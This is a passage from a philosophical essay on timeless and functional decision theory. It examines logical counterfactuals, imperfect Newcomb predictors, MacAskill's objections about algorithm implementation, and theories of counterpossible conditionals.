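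It is also unclear which other computations a changed step should affect. The loop gets to 1,275 by adding 50 to 1,225. If we change only what happens in this run, a copy of the program elsewhere still returns 5050. If we change the fact that 1,225 + 50 is 1,275, every program that adds those numbers gets a different result, including those unrelated to the player. TDT needs a change that affects the copy without affecting unrelated programs.

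Mathematicians have a more familiar order, in which axioms and definitions come before theorems. Let T(*n*) be the sum of the numbers from 1 to *n*. If we define it by the running total, T(*n*) = T(*n* − 1) + *n* with T(0) = 0, Gauss's formula is a theorem. But we can also define T(*n*) as *n*(*n* + 1)/2 and prove the rule for running totals, because

*n*(*n* + 1)/2 − (*n* − 1)*n*/2 = *n*.

Axioms are similarly interchangeable. Given the other usual axioms of plane geometry, the parallel postulate and Pythagoras's theorem each imply the other. The same theorems follow whichever we choose as the axiom, so the order reflects how someone organised the subject. An agent's output would also come late in any such order. If the agent changed its output and kept the axioms, the axioms would still imply the original output.

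Some philosophers believe facts have an order that doesn't depend on how anyone presents the subject. One fact *grounds* another if the second holds in virtue of the first. On the usual view, a set exists because its members do, and "A and B" is true because A is true and B is true. Kasirzadeh (2021) lists grounding among the topics in a wider debate about non-causal explanations. Defenders usually hold that grounding runs one way and never in a circle, so it would meet two of the three demands.

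Grounding also gives a good answer to Drescher's example. X, the claim that exactly one of D and E is true, holds because of the truth values of D and E, and X doesn't explain the value of the digit of pi. The arrows therefore point from D and E to X, even if the player learned X first.

It is less helpful with Gauss's sum. Neither the formula nor the loop returns 5050 because the other does. Perhaps both outputs are effects of the same, more basic facts about numbers. If so, a player who set the loop's output by cutting its dependence on those facts would leave the formula's output unchanged. To change both, the player would have to change the basic facts, and with them a great deal of other arithmetic.

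### Explanations that vary a mathematical fact

Philosophers who study mathematical explanation have proposed a procedure much like an intervention. Their standard example is cicadas that emerge every 13 or 17 years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* calls this perhaps the most discussed case. Both numbers are prime, which helps the insects avoid predators that also appear in cycles. A cicada with a 14-year cycle would coincide with predators on cycles of 1, 2, 7 or 14 years, while one with a 13-year cycle coincides only with those on cycles of 1 or 13 years.

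Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017), in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, ask what would have happened if 13 had also had the factors 2 and 6. They choose which facts to hold fixed, change the factors of 13, and trace the consequences. If ordinary arithmetic stayed the same, 2 × 6 would be both 12 and 13, so they replace multiplication with a function that returns 13 for 2 × 6 and otherwise behaves as before. They also hold fixed the correspondence between numbers and years, so a 13-year period would divide into two-year or six-year parts. Cicadas with a 13-year cycle would then meet more predators, so they would not have evolved that cycle.

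The procedure can also show that a mathematical change makes no difference. If 19 and 23 had been factors of 13, the cicadas would still have kept their cycle, because ecological constraints rule out predators with such long cycles. Baron and colleagues then represent the explanation in the kind of structural-equation diagram that causal modellers use, with some nodes for claims about common multiples and others for claims about animals.

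To address the problem of interventions, Baron and colleagues recommend holding fixed only as much of mathematics as we can without causing a contradiction. If there is more than one way to do this, the person asking should choose the one that suits their interests. In Drescher's example, if we change D, we can either keep E and give up X or keep X and give up E. Baron and colleagues allow either, so their procedure leaves open the question that Yudkowsky's graph was supposed to settle.

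They also want a "surgical strike" that isolates the change from the rest of mathematics, whereas TDT needs some changes to spread. If the loop had returned 5051, the most surgical approach would be to leave the formula's output at 5050 and give up the theorem that the two agree. The player's choice would then have no effect on a predictor who used the formula.

The correspondence between mathematics and the world requires similar choices. Numbers describe gravity as well as insects, and if a change in arithmetic altered the law of gravity, there might be no galaxies and so no cicadas. Baron and colleagues therefore hold fixed only the correspondence between numbers and the cicadas' life cycles. They assume that their statements about cicadas are true and work out what has to stay fixed to make them so, without trying to justify the choice. This is reasonable for their purpose, but a decision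 theorist can't do the same, because causal theorists and followers of TDT disagree about which statements of this kind to accept.

*Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation* also objects that if 13 had different factors, the structure of the numbers would change, and the counterfactual would no longer be about the natural numbers. Baron and colleagues had argued that a number keeps most of its properties under such a change. If 17 were composite, for example, it would still come between 16 and 18. That argument is harder to extend to a fully specified computation, which may have no other output that could stay the same and no steps that could lead to a different output.

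These accounts are better at giving explanations a direction. Povich, in *The Narrow Ontic Counterfactual Account of Distinctively Mathematical Explanation*, requires this of any account of how mathematics explains physical facts. *The Narrow Counterfactual Account of Distinctively Mathematical Explanation* illustrates it with Terry, who can't untie a shoelace because it contains a trefoil knot, which can't be rearranged into an unknotted loop. If the trefoil could be, Terry would have untied the shoelace. It is much less plausible that if he had untied the shoelace, it would have contained a trefoil.

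The direction here runs from mathematics to a shoelace, like the arrow from a product to a display, and doesn't put one mathematical fact before another. In *A Counterfactual Approach to Explanation in Mathematics*, Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2020) extend their account to explanations within mathematics and model an example in which one mathematical fact explains another. An explanatory order among mathematical facts would be the nearest thing to Yudkowsky's graph, but it might point the wrong way for a decision. Gauss's pairing of the numbers arguably explains why the loop ends at 5050. That would put the formula upstream of the loop's result, but a player whose computation works like the loop needs the formula to be downstream.

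### A symmetric layer beneath a directed one

Yudkowsky preferred a diagram that needs no order among mathematical facts. In the lower layer of his two-layer repair, mathematical inferences run in both directions, and arrows represent only their physical effects. This works well for Gauss's sum, because a player can suppose an output for either procedure and infer the other. Two players who use different procedures can therefore each count the other's output as varying with their own. Loops of implication are harmless because nothing in the lower layer is supposed to be a cause.

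The difficulty comes from facts that determine the agent's output. Suppose a program calculates a distant digit of pi and takes both boxes if and only if the digit is zero. Anyone can prove this link between digit and choice by reading the program, without observing any effect of the choice. If inference is allowed in both directions, assuming that the program returns "both boxes" implies that the digit is zero. Yudkowsky had asked Drescher for an example of a mistaken dependence that came from mathematical reasoning alone, and this seems to be one.

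An agent that, unlike this program, chooses by comparing expected utilities has the same problem with the values of its options. Symmetric inference would again let it conclude that action 6 must be worth at least 7, so TDT still has to cut the output off from whatever determines it. To make the cut, the agent has to distinguish the facts that determine its output from the facts that its output determines, but the symmetric layer treats both alike.

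The order of steps can supply this distinction. The program finds the digit before it returns an answer, and an agent that compares options evaluates them before it chooses. The agent could cut its output off from those earlier steps and leave the rest of the lower layer symmetric. This requires much less than a causal order for all of mathematics, but the agent must still recognise the earlier steps when they appear elsewhere in another form.

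A predictor can make even this limited cut difficult. Suppose the predictor foresees what the program will do by calculating the same digit of pi. The prediction is reliable, so TDT should let it vary with the program's output. But the prediction depends only on the digit, which the program finds before it chooses, so the prediction can't change unless the digit does. If the cut holds the digit fixed, it removes the link between the program's output and an accurate prediction.

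## Unlike programs, imperfect predictors and physical implementation

Most of the predictors discussed so far run the player's decision computation, or a shortcut that provably gives the same answer. Newcomb's Predictor may do neither. We know only that it has an excellent record. It could work from a rough psychological model, the player's past conduct, or statistics about people of the player's nationality. If logical dependence covers only exact copies and provable equivalents, it is too narrow to handle most versions of Newcomb's problem, which TDT was meant to solve.

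### Prediction without simulation

Yudkowsky imagines a Predictor that tries to use as little computing power as possible. If it skips only steps that provably don't affect Andy's answer, its computation and Andy's share a logical node. But the Predictor may be able to predict well without any such proof. Suppose Andy will choose in a room with green walls, and the Predictor simulates him a million times in rooms of every colour except green. In 999 out of 1,000 simulations, he takes only box B. The Predictor can then be 99.9% confident about the real Andy without running his decision computation, whose inputs include the green walls.

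This method works because the colour has no bearing on Andy's reasons. An Andy who sees red walls may suspect that the colour matters, but he can't tell which choice it favours, so he reasons as he would in a blue room. If he knew that only the Andy in the green room was real, the simulations might be a poor guide. They would also be less useful if Andy were so undecided that tiny disturbances could change his choice. In that case 70% of the simulated Andys might take one box and 30% might take both.

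Mathematicians use quick computations that give probable answers about slower ones. Yudkowsky's example is the Rabin–Miller test, which checks whether a number is prime by trying randomly chosen numbers called bases. A number that isn't prime passes for at most a quarter of the possible bases, so its chance of passing five independent trials is at most 1 in 1,024.

To represent a prediction of this sort, Yudkowsky rules out giving Andy's computation and the Predictor's two unconnected logical nodes. The nodes would then be independent, and an observer who saw Andy take one box would learn nothing about what the box contained. He instead draws an arrow from Andy's logical node to an ordinary physical variable for the prediction, and labels it with the Predictor's accuracy. For a Predictor that is right 999 times in 1,000, the arrow carries these probabilities:

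- P(prediction is "one box" | Andy's computation returns "one box") = 0.999
- P(prediction is "one box" | Andy's computation returns "both boxes") = 0.001

The prediction needs its own logical node only if the Predictor's computation runs in more than one place. Yudkowsky adds that the choice of approximation, and so whether it goes wrong in Andy's case, is a discoverable fact about the world.

He also gives a practical reason for the arrow's direction. If we changed a parameter in Andy's algorithm, the Predictor would change its simulation, but if the Predictor changed its simulation, Andy would carry on as before. This is true, and it shows that the prediction depends on which computation Andy runs. But an algorithm with a new parameter is a different computation. To apply TDT, we need to know what the prediction would be if the same computation returned a different answer, and we can't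 find that out by editing Andy's program.

Yudkowsky describes his reasoning here as "somewhat ad-hoc". He traces the problem to the poor fit between causal diagrams and mathematical uncertainty. If the arrow ever led an agent to give a high probability to a world it could know was improbable, he would discard the arrow and look for something better.

### How accurate the Predictor must be

Let *q* be the probability that the Predictor is right, whichever choice the player makes. If the prediction varies with the player's choice, the two options have these expected values:

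- taking only box B: *q* × $1,000,000
- taking both boxes: (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

| Accuracy | Take only box B | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 51% | $510,000 | $491,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 99.9% | $999,000 | $2,000 |

The options are equal when 2*q* = 1.001, which gives an accuracy of 50.05%. Any accuracy above that makes taking one box the better choice. More generally, taking one box is better if it raises the probability that box B is full by more than 0.1 percentage points, because the gain then outweighs the $1,000 in the other box.

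The threshold is so low that a Predictor can meet it with very crude methods that are nothing like running the player's algorithm. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that Scots might tend to take one box and the English both, so the Predictor needs to know only the player's nationality. The Predictor might instead look at how the player has acted before, or paint the transparent box in the player's favourite colour to make it hard to leave behind.

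We can put numbers on the example of nationality. Suppose that 1,000 Scots and 1,000 English people play. Of the Scots, 900 take one box and 100 take both, while the English do the reverse. The Predictor fills box B for every Scot and leaves it empty for everyone else, so it is right 90% of the time. Players who take one box average $900,000 and players who take both average $101,000, exactly as in the table above. The results are very different when we compare players of the same nationality:

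| | Take only box B | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor checks nationality, Scottish player | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Predictor checks nationality, English player | $0 | $1,000 |
| Predictor models the player with 90% accuracy, any player | $900,000 | $101,000 |

When the Predictor checks only nationality, a Scot who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than a Scot who takes one. People who take one box do better on average overall only because most of them are Scots. The Predictor's record is 90% in either game, so a player can't tell from the record alone whether the prediction would vary with their choice. Yudkowsky has already assumed that the prediction would vary with the choice when he labels his arrow with an accuracy.

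TDT takes both boxes in the nationality game for the same reason it chews gum. Players know their nationality before they deliberate, and once they account for it, their choice gives no further information about the box. MacAskill expects FDT to do the same, because it would treat the link between choice and prediction as a mere statistical correlation. He argues that most ways of predicting people are like this, so FDT would take both boxes in most versions of the problem meant to motivate it.

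Abram Demski, who commented on MacAskill's draft, suggested that defenders could accept this result. MacAskill answers that the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on whether the Predictor ran a simulation or used some other method. He is right that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory recommends taking one box less often than a reader might expect. But the nationality game gives people who favor taking one box a reason to care about the method, because they usually argue that players who take one box end up richer, and this is false among the Scots.

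Past conduct is a harder case. A player's earlier choices came from much the same way of thinking as the present one, so a Predictor that studies them resembles Yudkowsky's Predictor, which simulates the player in differently coloured rooms. Both infer what a computation will return from what similar computations returned. If we allow that the simulations depend on Andy's present decision, it is hard to say why his choices last year don't depend on it too. But it sounds much stranger to say that he should choose as if he controlled those past choices.

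Most players won't know how the Predictor works. Yudkowsky represents this kind of uncertainty with a gating variable, which selects the computation the Predictor might be running. Suppose the player gives a probability of *g* to the Predictor's modelling them with 90% accuracy, and otherwise expects it to check their nationality. Modelling makes a full box 80 percentage points more likely if the player takes one box, so taking one box is better by

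*g* × 0.8 × $1,000,000 − $1,000,

which is positive for any *g* above 0.125%. In practice, then, TDT takes both boxes only when the player is almost certain that the Predictor uses crude statistics. An excellent record also makes this less likely, since nationality would hardly predict 99.9% of individual choices. This reduces the number of cases where MacAskill's objection applies, but it relies on a clear difference between a Predictor that models the player and one that doesn't.

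### From crude statistics to simulation

MacAskill argues that there is no sharp line between a statistical regularity and a prediction. He describes a physical process, S, that tends both to make people take one box and to put money in that box. If nothing else is involved, FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that another agent examines S, sees that it will make the player take one box, and puts money in the box for that reason. MacAskill presumes that FDT would now recommend taking one box, and asks why it should matter that S influences the money through an agent.

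A defender can reply that the player should take both boxes whether the money comes directly from S or from an agent who only checks for S, because such an agent is like the Predictor who only checks nationality. The recommendation changes only if the agent also works out what the player will conclude from the situation.

MacAskill's other example is harder to answer. He imagines a sequence of cases in which S gradually becomes more complicated until it is a full Predictor. At some point FDT must switch from recommending both boxes to recommending one, so a tiny change in the physical makeup of S would determine what the player ought to do.

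Every theory based on expected utility has thresholds. A person may buy insurance at $100 and refuse it at $101, and nobody considers this strange, because at such prices the two options are almost equally good. MacAskill's sequence is troubling because the jump is so large. Suppose that S matches the player's choice 99% of the time throughout. If dependence is either present or absent, then taking both boxes is better by $1,000 just before the switch, and taking one box is better by $979,000 just after it, although almost nothing about S has changed.

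The jump disappears if dependence comes in degrees. Let *d* be the amount by which choosing one box, rather than both, raises the probability that box B is full. The expected advantage of taking one box is then *d* × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which grows smoothly along the sequence if *d* does. It is −$100 when *d* is 0.09%, zero at 0.1% and $100 at 0.11%. The recommendation still changes at 0.1%, but near that point the two choices have almost the same expected payoff.

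This reply requires a definition of *d* for a rough model. Suppose Andy weighs five considerations and the Predictor's model includes three of them. If Andy's computation had returned "both boxes" instead of "one box", the prediction might have changed too, but only if the difference came from one of those three considerations. The supposition specifies Andy's final answer but not which step went differently. The Predictor's success rate with other people can't settle whether the prediction would have changed, because it describes what happens when different computations return different answers, not what would happen if Andy's returned a different one. So a smooth scale is the right kind of answer to MacAskill, but nobody has shown how to measure where a Predictor falls on it.

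### Which algorithm a machine runs

MacAskill argues that even when a Predictor does run a simulation, no objective fact determines whether the simulation runs the player's algorithm. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that is identical except that its minus signs are reversed, so it shows −5 where the ordinary one shows 5. If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so the two run different algorithms. If people in the foreign country write positive numbers with a minus sign and negative numbers without one, the calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes, and that which algorithm each runs depends on how we interpret its display. FDT would then recommend taking one box under one interpretation of the Predictor's simulation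 and both boxes under another.

TDT can handle the minus sign without choosing an interpretation. Let R be the unknown product of 678 and 987. One display shows R and the other shows −R, so an observer who sees 669186 on the first can predict −669186 on the second, whatever people abroad mean by the sign. A single logical node with an arrow to each display represents this relationship correctly.

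Relabelling a Predictor is just as harmless. Suppose its simulation lights a lamp when the simulated player takes one box, and a machine puts the million in the box when the lamp is on. If an engineer rewires the lamp to light when the simulated player takes both boxes, and the machine to fill the box when the lamp is off, the same players get the million. To predict the contents, a player needs to know how the lamp and the machine are wired, but not what the lamp means.

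It is less clear how much relabelling to allow. Two philosophers, Hilary Putnam and John Searle, had already argued that unlimited relabelling makes computation trivial. In 1988, Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object goes through the states of every finite automaton, a simple abstract machine with a limited number of states. His method works for a cup of tea. As it cools, the tea passes through four different physical states at four successive moments. Suppose that Andy's program also has four stages:

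1. read the rules;
2. evaluate taking one box;
3. evaluate taking both;
4. return "one box".

If we pair the first state of the tea with the first stage, the second with the second, and so on, the tea has carried out Andy's program. If we instead label the last state "return 'both boxes'", the tea has carried out a different program. Searle wrote in 1990 that, on the standard definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program.

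MacAskill assumes much less than this, only that most accounts of computation rely on a mapping between physical and computational states, and that several mappings may be available. He supposes that some process in the US economy happens to match FDT's algorithm. An FDT agent that imagines a different output would then also have to imagine a different economy, even though the economy has nothing to do with its choice.

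The philosopher David Chalmers gave an influential reply to Putnam and Searle in the 1990s. He requires the mapping to cover both what the system did and what it would have done in other states and with other inputs. He also requires separate parts of the computation's state to correspond to separate parts of the system. The tea fails these tests. If the small box had held $2,000,000, Andy's program would have returned "both boxes", but nothing in the cup would have happened differently. A reader of a later essay against FDT used Chalmers's account to answer MacAskill, arguing that the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels.

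A decision computation in TDT has fixed inputs and can unfold in only one way, so we have to apply the test to the general algorithm, of which the decision computation is one run. Chalmers also accepts that a single system can implement many computations at once, so his account rules out the absurd cases without always picking out one algorithm. It also can't cover a Predictor who implements no part of the player's algorithm.

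TDT has another answer to the example of the economy. Only someone who already knows which states the tea went through can assign the four labels. A player who imagines taking both boxes therefore can't use the labels to predict anything new about the tea. An accidental match with the economy is equally uninformative if we can find it only afterwards. If the match were reliable and the player knew about it in advance, the matching process would be another working copy of the player's algorithm, and TDT should count its effects, however odd that seems.

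This answer relies on Yudkowsky's original definition of dependence, which he had to restrict to stop a choice from controlling a digit of pi. An agent can't apply the restriction without knowing what counts as computing its decision, so TDT can't entirely avoid the question of implementation.

### Implementation relative to a model

Another response is to deny that the theory needs an objective fact about which algorithm a machine runs. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise that their probabilities and diagrams describe an agent's model of its situation, not the situation itself, and that the agent's hypothetical scenarios are tools, like notes on scratch paper. Similarly, we could treat "this machine runs my algorithm" as part of a model. An agent would include an arrow from its logical node to the machine if that improved its predictions, just as an engineer treats a switch as on or off and ignores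 its atoms.

On this view, the foreign calculator has no true interpretation that the agent must find. The agent can use either convention and expect the same displays, as long as it is consistent. It also has no reason to include the tea, since the arrow would not help it predict anything. A commenter sympathetic to FDT agreed that a physical system doesn't correspond to a unique function, and similarly thought that researchers should first ask what agents need such comparisons for.

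The proposal works well for beliefs, because an agent can check a model's predictions against what happens, but it is less satisfactory for choices. Suppose two models give the same probabilities to everything the agent will observe, but one has an arrow from the agent's logical node to the Predictor's guess, while the other instead has arrows from the agent's upbringing to both. An agent using the first model takes one box, and an agent using the second takes both boxes. When Yudkowsky and Soares compare decision theories, they assume that the agents' models accurately portray their situations. If an accurate model must have the right arrows, some fact must determine which arrows are right.

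### Attempts to define subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish subjunctive dependence on a shared function from mere correlation using two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that are both pink by coincidence. If the person in Paris had bought a green one, the calculator in Tokyo would still be pink. Causation counts as a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe in Paris who writes down whatever the calculator shows would have written something different if it had shown something different.

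They say that an imperfect predictor's inaccurate model weakens the dependence without eliminating it, and that the prediction and the act must agree "insofar as" the Predictor makes no errors. But this agreement holds for every Predictor, including one that checks only nationality, since a prediction without errors is by definition one that matches the act. In their account, Newcomb's Predictor is different because it contains a representation of the player's decision function, which they assume in describing the problem. They don't say how accurate or detailed the representation has to be.

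*Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares, also defended FDT in a leading philosophy journal, *The Journal of Philosophy*, in 2020. It describes subjunctive dependence as a relation between multiple implementations of the same mathematical function, which have the same results, even in hypothetical cases, "for logical rather than causal reasons". This covers identical twins and perfect simulations, but it presupposes an account of implementation, and a Predictor with a rough model computes a different function. Schwarz recounts in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's own paper on FDT for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, and that the editors rejected it.

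The dispute resumed in the first half of 2026, when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog published *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. The essay repeats MacAskill's objection about calculators and adds a more basic one about algorithms that are similar but not identical. For example, you might be playing against your brother, or you might be Claude Opus 4.6 playing against Claude Opus 4.7, the next version of the same AI model. The essay argues that no fact could settle whether the other algorithm would also have returned something different if yours had. It concludes that FDT gives no advice in Newcomb's problem unless the Predictor runs an exact simulation.

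That conclusion is too strong, because a shortcut that provably gives the player's answer is not an exact simulation but still determines what the prediction would be. The essay does, however, test several ways to extend the relation beyond such cases:

- **Use everything you would expect on learning your algorithm's output.** Suppose a gene makes people likely to take both boxes, and the Predictor checks only for the gene. Learning that your algorithm takes one box would be evidence that you lack the gene, so this rule recommends one box. By the same reasoning, it tells people not to smoke when a lesion causes both smoking and illness. The result is a form of evidential decision theory.
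- **Count only what you would expect about other algorithms.** A lesion isn't an algorithm, so this seems to help. But suppose an algorithm checks whether you have the lesion, and if you do, it damages your health and makes you more likely to smoke. The unwanted correlation now passes through an algorithm, and the rule again tells you not to smoke.
- **Measure how similar the algorithms are.** The measure would have to ignore irrelevant resemblances, such as whether two people make similar jokes. It also couldn't simply report how often their decisions match, because that would be correlation again. The essay doubts that any measure is uniquely correct.

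The gene and lesion examples apply only partly to TDT, because it first takes account of the agent's known preferences, a step that the essay's rules leave out. That step doesn't help with the problem of similarity.

The essay also describes a paradox. Your opponent in a prisoner's dilemma has been psychologically identical to you at all times before the game, and they defect. You should therefore defect too, but then you both run the same algorithm, so you should cooperate. If you cooperate, you run different algorithms, so you should defect after all. This paradox arises only if the players' final choices help determine which algorithm they run. TDT identifies a computation by its steps and inputs, before it returns an output. Two players with the same program and the same inputs will therefore make the same choice, so players whose choices could differ were running different computations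 from the start.

### Replies to the 2026 essay

One reader replied to the essay with a proof that does not rely on correlation or an exact copy. A player in a red room runs a program written in the programming language C. The opponent, in a blue room, runs the program in "c", an imaginary language that swaps the meanings of upper-case and lower-case letters. The player reasons as follows.

1. Suppose that my program cooperates in my situation.
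2. Take the record of that run and exchange "red" and "blue" throughout. The result is also a valid run, so the program cooperates in a blue room against an opponent in a red one.
3. Translating a program from C to c never changes what it does, so my opponent cooperates too.

The same steps show that if the player's program defects, so does the opponent's. The player therefore cooperates. As a general test, the reader proposed that two programs are the same for the agent's purposes if knowing one program's output helps the agent work out the other's. The test fails for a short sum, because anyone can find the answer directly, but an agent that is still deliberating doesn't yet know its own output.

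This is a good answer to the case of the calculators with reversed signs. It uses only proofs about programs, so it doesn't depend on observing an effect of the decision. It works because the players differ only by a change of names. If the program treated red rooms differently from blue ones, the second step would fail. A brother differs from you in many ways that renaming can't remove, so the proof doesn't extend to him.

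The essay also objects that FDT can treat two predictors differently even if their predictions always agree, for example when one checks a gene and the other runs a simulation. Another reader replied that if the simulation is wrong in exactly the same cases as the genetic test, its result always follows the gene, whatever FDT recommends. FDT should therefore treat the simulation's result as unaffected by its recommendation, and recommend taking both boxes with either predictor. The reply is persuasive, and it suggests testing a supposed simulation by checking whether its result differs between people who have the same gene but reach different decisions.

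A third reader thought the essay held FDT to an unfair standard, because Pearl's account of causation also doesn't explain what an intervention ultimately is. But experimenters can at least test physical interventions, and nobody has a comparable way to check whether a brother's decision would have changed if one's own had.

*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* responds to both MacAskill and the essay by separating two parts of FDT. One part tells an agent to act as it would have committed itself to act in advance. The post argues that people can make such a general commitment now. If a Predictor examines them later, the commitment is an ordinary physical cause of what the Predictor finds, even if the Predictor uses only a rough model. Explaining why taking one box pays then doesn't require logical dependence. Predictors who made their predictions before the commitment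 would be an exception, but the post argues that hardly any could have modelled people closely enough for this to matter.

The post does not solve the other part of FDT, which concerns what would happen if the agent chose differently. According to a footnote, an agent still needs the correct counterfactuals when it decides what to commit to in a situation with someone similar but not identical to it. If two brothers in separate rooms never examine each other, neither brother's commitment physically affects the other's choice. Before committing to cooperate, each still has to judge whether the other's choice would vary with his own.

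## What would be true if a computation returned something else

A player judging whether his brother's choice would vary with his own has to suppose that his own reasoning had ended differently, which is impossible if that reasoning is a deterministic computation. If Andy's decision computation returns "one box", that result is as necessary as the fact that 678 × 987 is 669186. The sentence "if it had returned 'both boxes', box B would have been empty" therefore has an impossible condition. Philosophers call such a conditional a *counterpossible*, and a TDT agent relies on one whenever it evaluates an action that it won't take.

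Andy can consider both outputs because he doesn't yet know which is impossible. He also needs to know what would follow from each, but the best-known theory of counterfactuals gives him no useful answer.

### The standard account

The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed that theory in the 1960s and 1970s. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. "If it had rained, they would have cancelled the match" is true if they cancel the match in all the rainy worlds most like ours.

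A counterpossible supposes something impossible, so there are no possible worlds in which to check it. Alexander Kocurek explains the result with an analogy in his survey *Counterpossibles*. If there are no zebras in an office, "all the zebras in the office are wearing pants" is trivially true. In the same way, every counterpossible is true, no matter what its second half is. Lewis accepted this: "If that were so, anything you like would be true!"

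Suppose that Andy's computation in fact returns "one box" and earns him $1,000,000. On the standard account, all of these are true:

- If it returned "both boxes", box B would be empty and Andy would get $1,000.
- If it returned "both boxes", box B would be full and Andy would get $1,001,000.
- If it returned "both boxes", Andy would get exactly what he gets for taking one.

Every true claim that taking both boxes would be worse is matched by a true claim that it would be better, so the options are tied. Expected value doesn't break the tie, because a full box and an empty box would each have a probability of 100%, and weights that add up to 200% don't give an average. Kocurek also considers the view that nearly all counterpossibles are false. On that view, every outcome would have a probability of zero, so Andy still couldn't rank his options.

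### Explosion

Classical logic leads to the same trouble through a rule called *explosion*, which states that a contradiction entails every statement. If A and not-A are both true, then any statement B follows.

1. A is true, so "A or B" is true.
2. A is also false, so B must be the part of "A or B" that is true.

If 1 stands for "one box" and 0 for "both boxes", the steps of Andy's computation lead to 1. Supposing that it returns 0 while keeping those steps gives 1 = 0, which implies other false equations. Multiplying both sides by a million implies that a full box and an empty box hold the same amount. Multiplying both sides of 1 = 0 by 18 and adding 669168 gives 669186 = 669168, so the two candidate products in the calculator example are equal too.

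Changing one logical fact would therefore change all of mathematics if the graph included every consequence. An intervention avoids this because its effects follow only the graph's arrows, so whether it succeeds depends on which connections the graph leaves out. Yudkowsky's two-layer repair is less effective at limiting the changes, because its mathematical layer allows inference in every direction. Even if Andy cuts his output off from his own earlier steps, the same steps appear in his copy, where they still lead to 1.

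In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues against FDT by noting that mathematicians accept "if A were the case, B would be the case" whenever they can derive B from A, even if B is absurd. If FDT's suppositions work this way, the opaque box would be empty if FDT recommended two boxes, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

### Williamson's defence of trivial truth

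The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues in a paper also called *Counterpossibles* that the trivial view is correct. His simplest argument starts from the plausible principle that if B is true in every possible world where A is true, then B would be true if A were. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the condition holds for every B.

He also appeals to proofs by contradiction, such as the proof that there is no largest prime. If there were a largest prime, *p*, we could multiply all the whole numbers from 1 to *p* together and add 1. The result would be prime, because no prime up to *p* divides it, but it would also not be prime, because it is larger than *p*. The proof uses both conditionals, so a theory that made either of them false would conflict with good mathematics.

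Williamson then explains why some counterpossibles seem false. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes tried to square the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, and is impossible. People reject the claim that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in South America would have cared. They imagine Hobbes alone in his room and decide that the children wouldn't have cared. Williamson thinks they are following a rule of thumb, which is to reject "if A, then not B" after accepting "if A, then B". The rule works when A is possible. A similar habit makes "every dolphin in Oxford has arms and legs" sound false, although it is trivially true if Oxford has no dolphins.

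If Williamson is right, TDT has a serious problem. When an impossible supposition entails both a claim and its negation, he expects people to accept whichever they reach first. Andy supposes that his computation returned "both boxes", and soon concludes that the copy would take both and box B would be empty. By another route he could have concluded that box B would be full. His ranking of the options would then depend on which conclusion he reached first, and a second agent with the same information could rank them the other way.

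Intuition alone doesn't justify the claim that Andy's copy would have agreed with him. *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?* (2026) explains that a rule of thumb's mistakes feel just as intuitive as its successes, so a theory built to match our intuitions may reproduce those mistakes.

### Adding impossible worlds

Critics of the trivial view think that some counterpossibles are true and others false. Kocurek notes in a survey that many philosophers still judge some counterpossibles false even when they know the "if" part is impossible, though they no longer make the mistake about the dolphins. *Against Vacuism* argues that scientists rely on both true and false counterpossibles, that this practice should outweigh the standard logic, and that the argument extends to mathematics.

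Nolan (1997), in *Impossible Worlds*, offers a theory of such conditionals and argues that its metaphysical and logical drawbacks are small. The usual method is to keep Lewis's account but delete the word "possible", so that a counterpossible is true if its second half holds in the closest worlds, possible or impossible, where its first half holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* gives two of the definitions of impossible worlds in use: ways that things could not have been, and worlds where the laws of logic fail.

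We can think of an impossible world as a set of sentences that need not include everything that follows from them. One such world contains "Andy's computation returns 0" and "678 × 987 = 669186" but not "1 = 0". This stops explosion and suggests a reply about the largest prime. Mathematicians consider only worlds that include all the relevant consequences when they are doing a proof, but they can be less strict in other conversations.

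The survey also describes a compromise by the philosopher Barbara Vetter that would be a problem for TDT. Vetter argues that counterpossibles can be false only when they are read as claims about evidence, not about what would have happened. The two readings can differ even for an ordinary conditional. Suppose a detective has narrowed the suspects to Jones and Smith, and then learns that Smith was abroad. "If it hadn't been Jones, it would have been Smith" is true as a report of why the detective questioned both men, but false as a claim about what would have happened. In Drescher's example, "if the player took both boxes, the digit of pi would be zero" is true on the evidential reading. But an agent needs the other reading to evaluate a choice, and Vetter considers every counterpossible trivially true on that reading.

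### Which impossible world is closest?

If impossible worlds are to help TDT, we need to know which of them are most like ours. Suppose again that Andy and his copy both return "one box". Here are three worlds in which Andy's computation returns "both boxes" in his own head:

| What changes | The copy takes | 678 × 987 | Andy receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run of the computation, but no other arithmetic | both boxes | 669186 | $1,000 |
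| Only Andy's own run | one box | 669186 | $1,001,000 |
| Every run, and much of arithmetic | both boxes | another number | unclear |

TDT requires the world in the top row to be the closest. Levinstein and Soares require the same of FDT when they say that all instances of a function "move in subjunctive lock-step". If we count altered events, however, the middle row is closer, because it changes one run instead of two. If the Predictor had run a million copies, the middle row would be closer by a much larger margin. TDT must therefore rank a world where one computation has two results as further from reality than a world with any number of altered runs.

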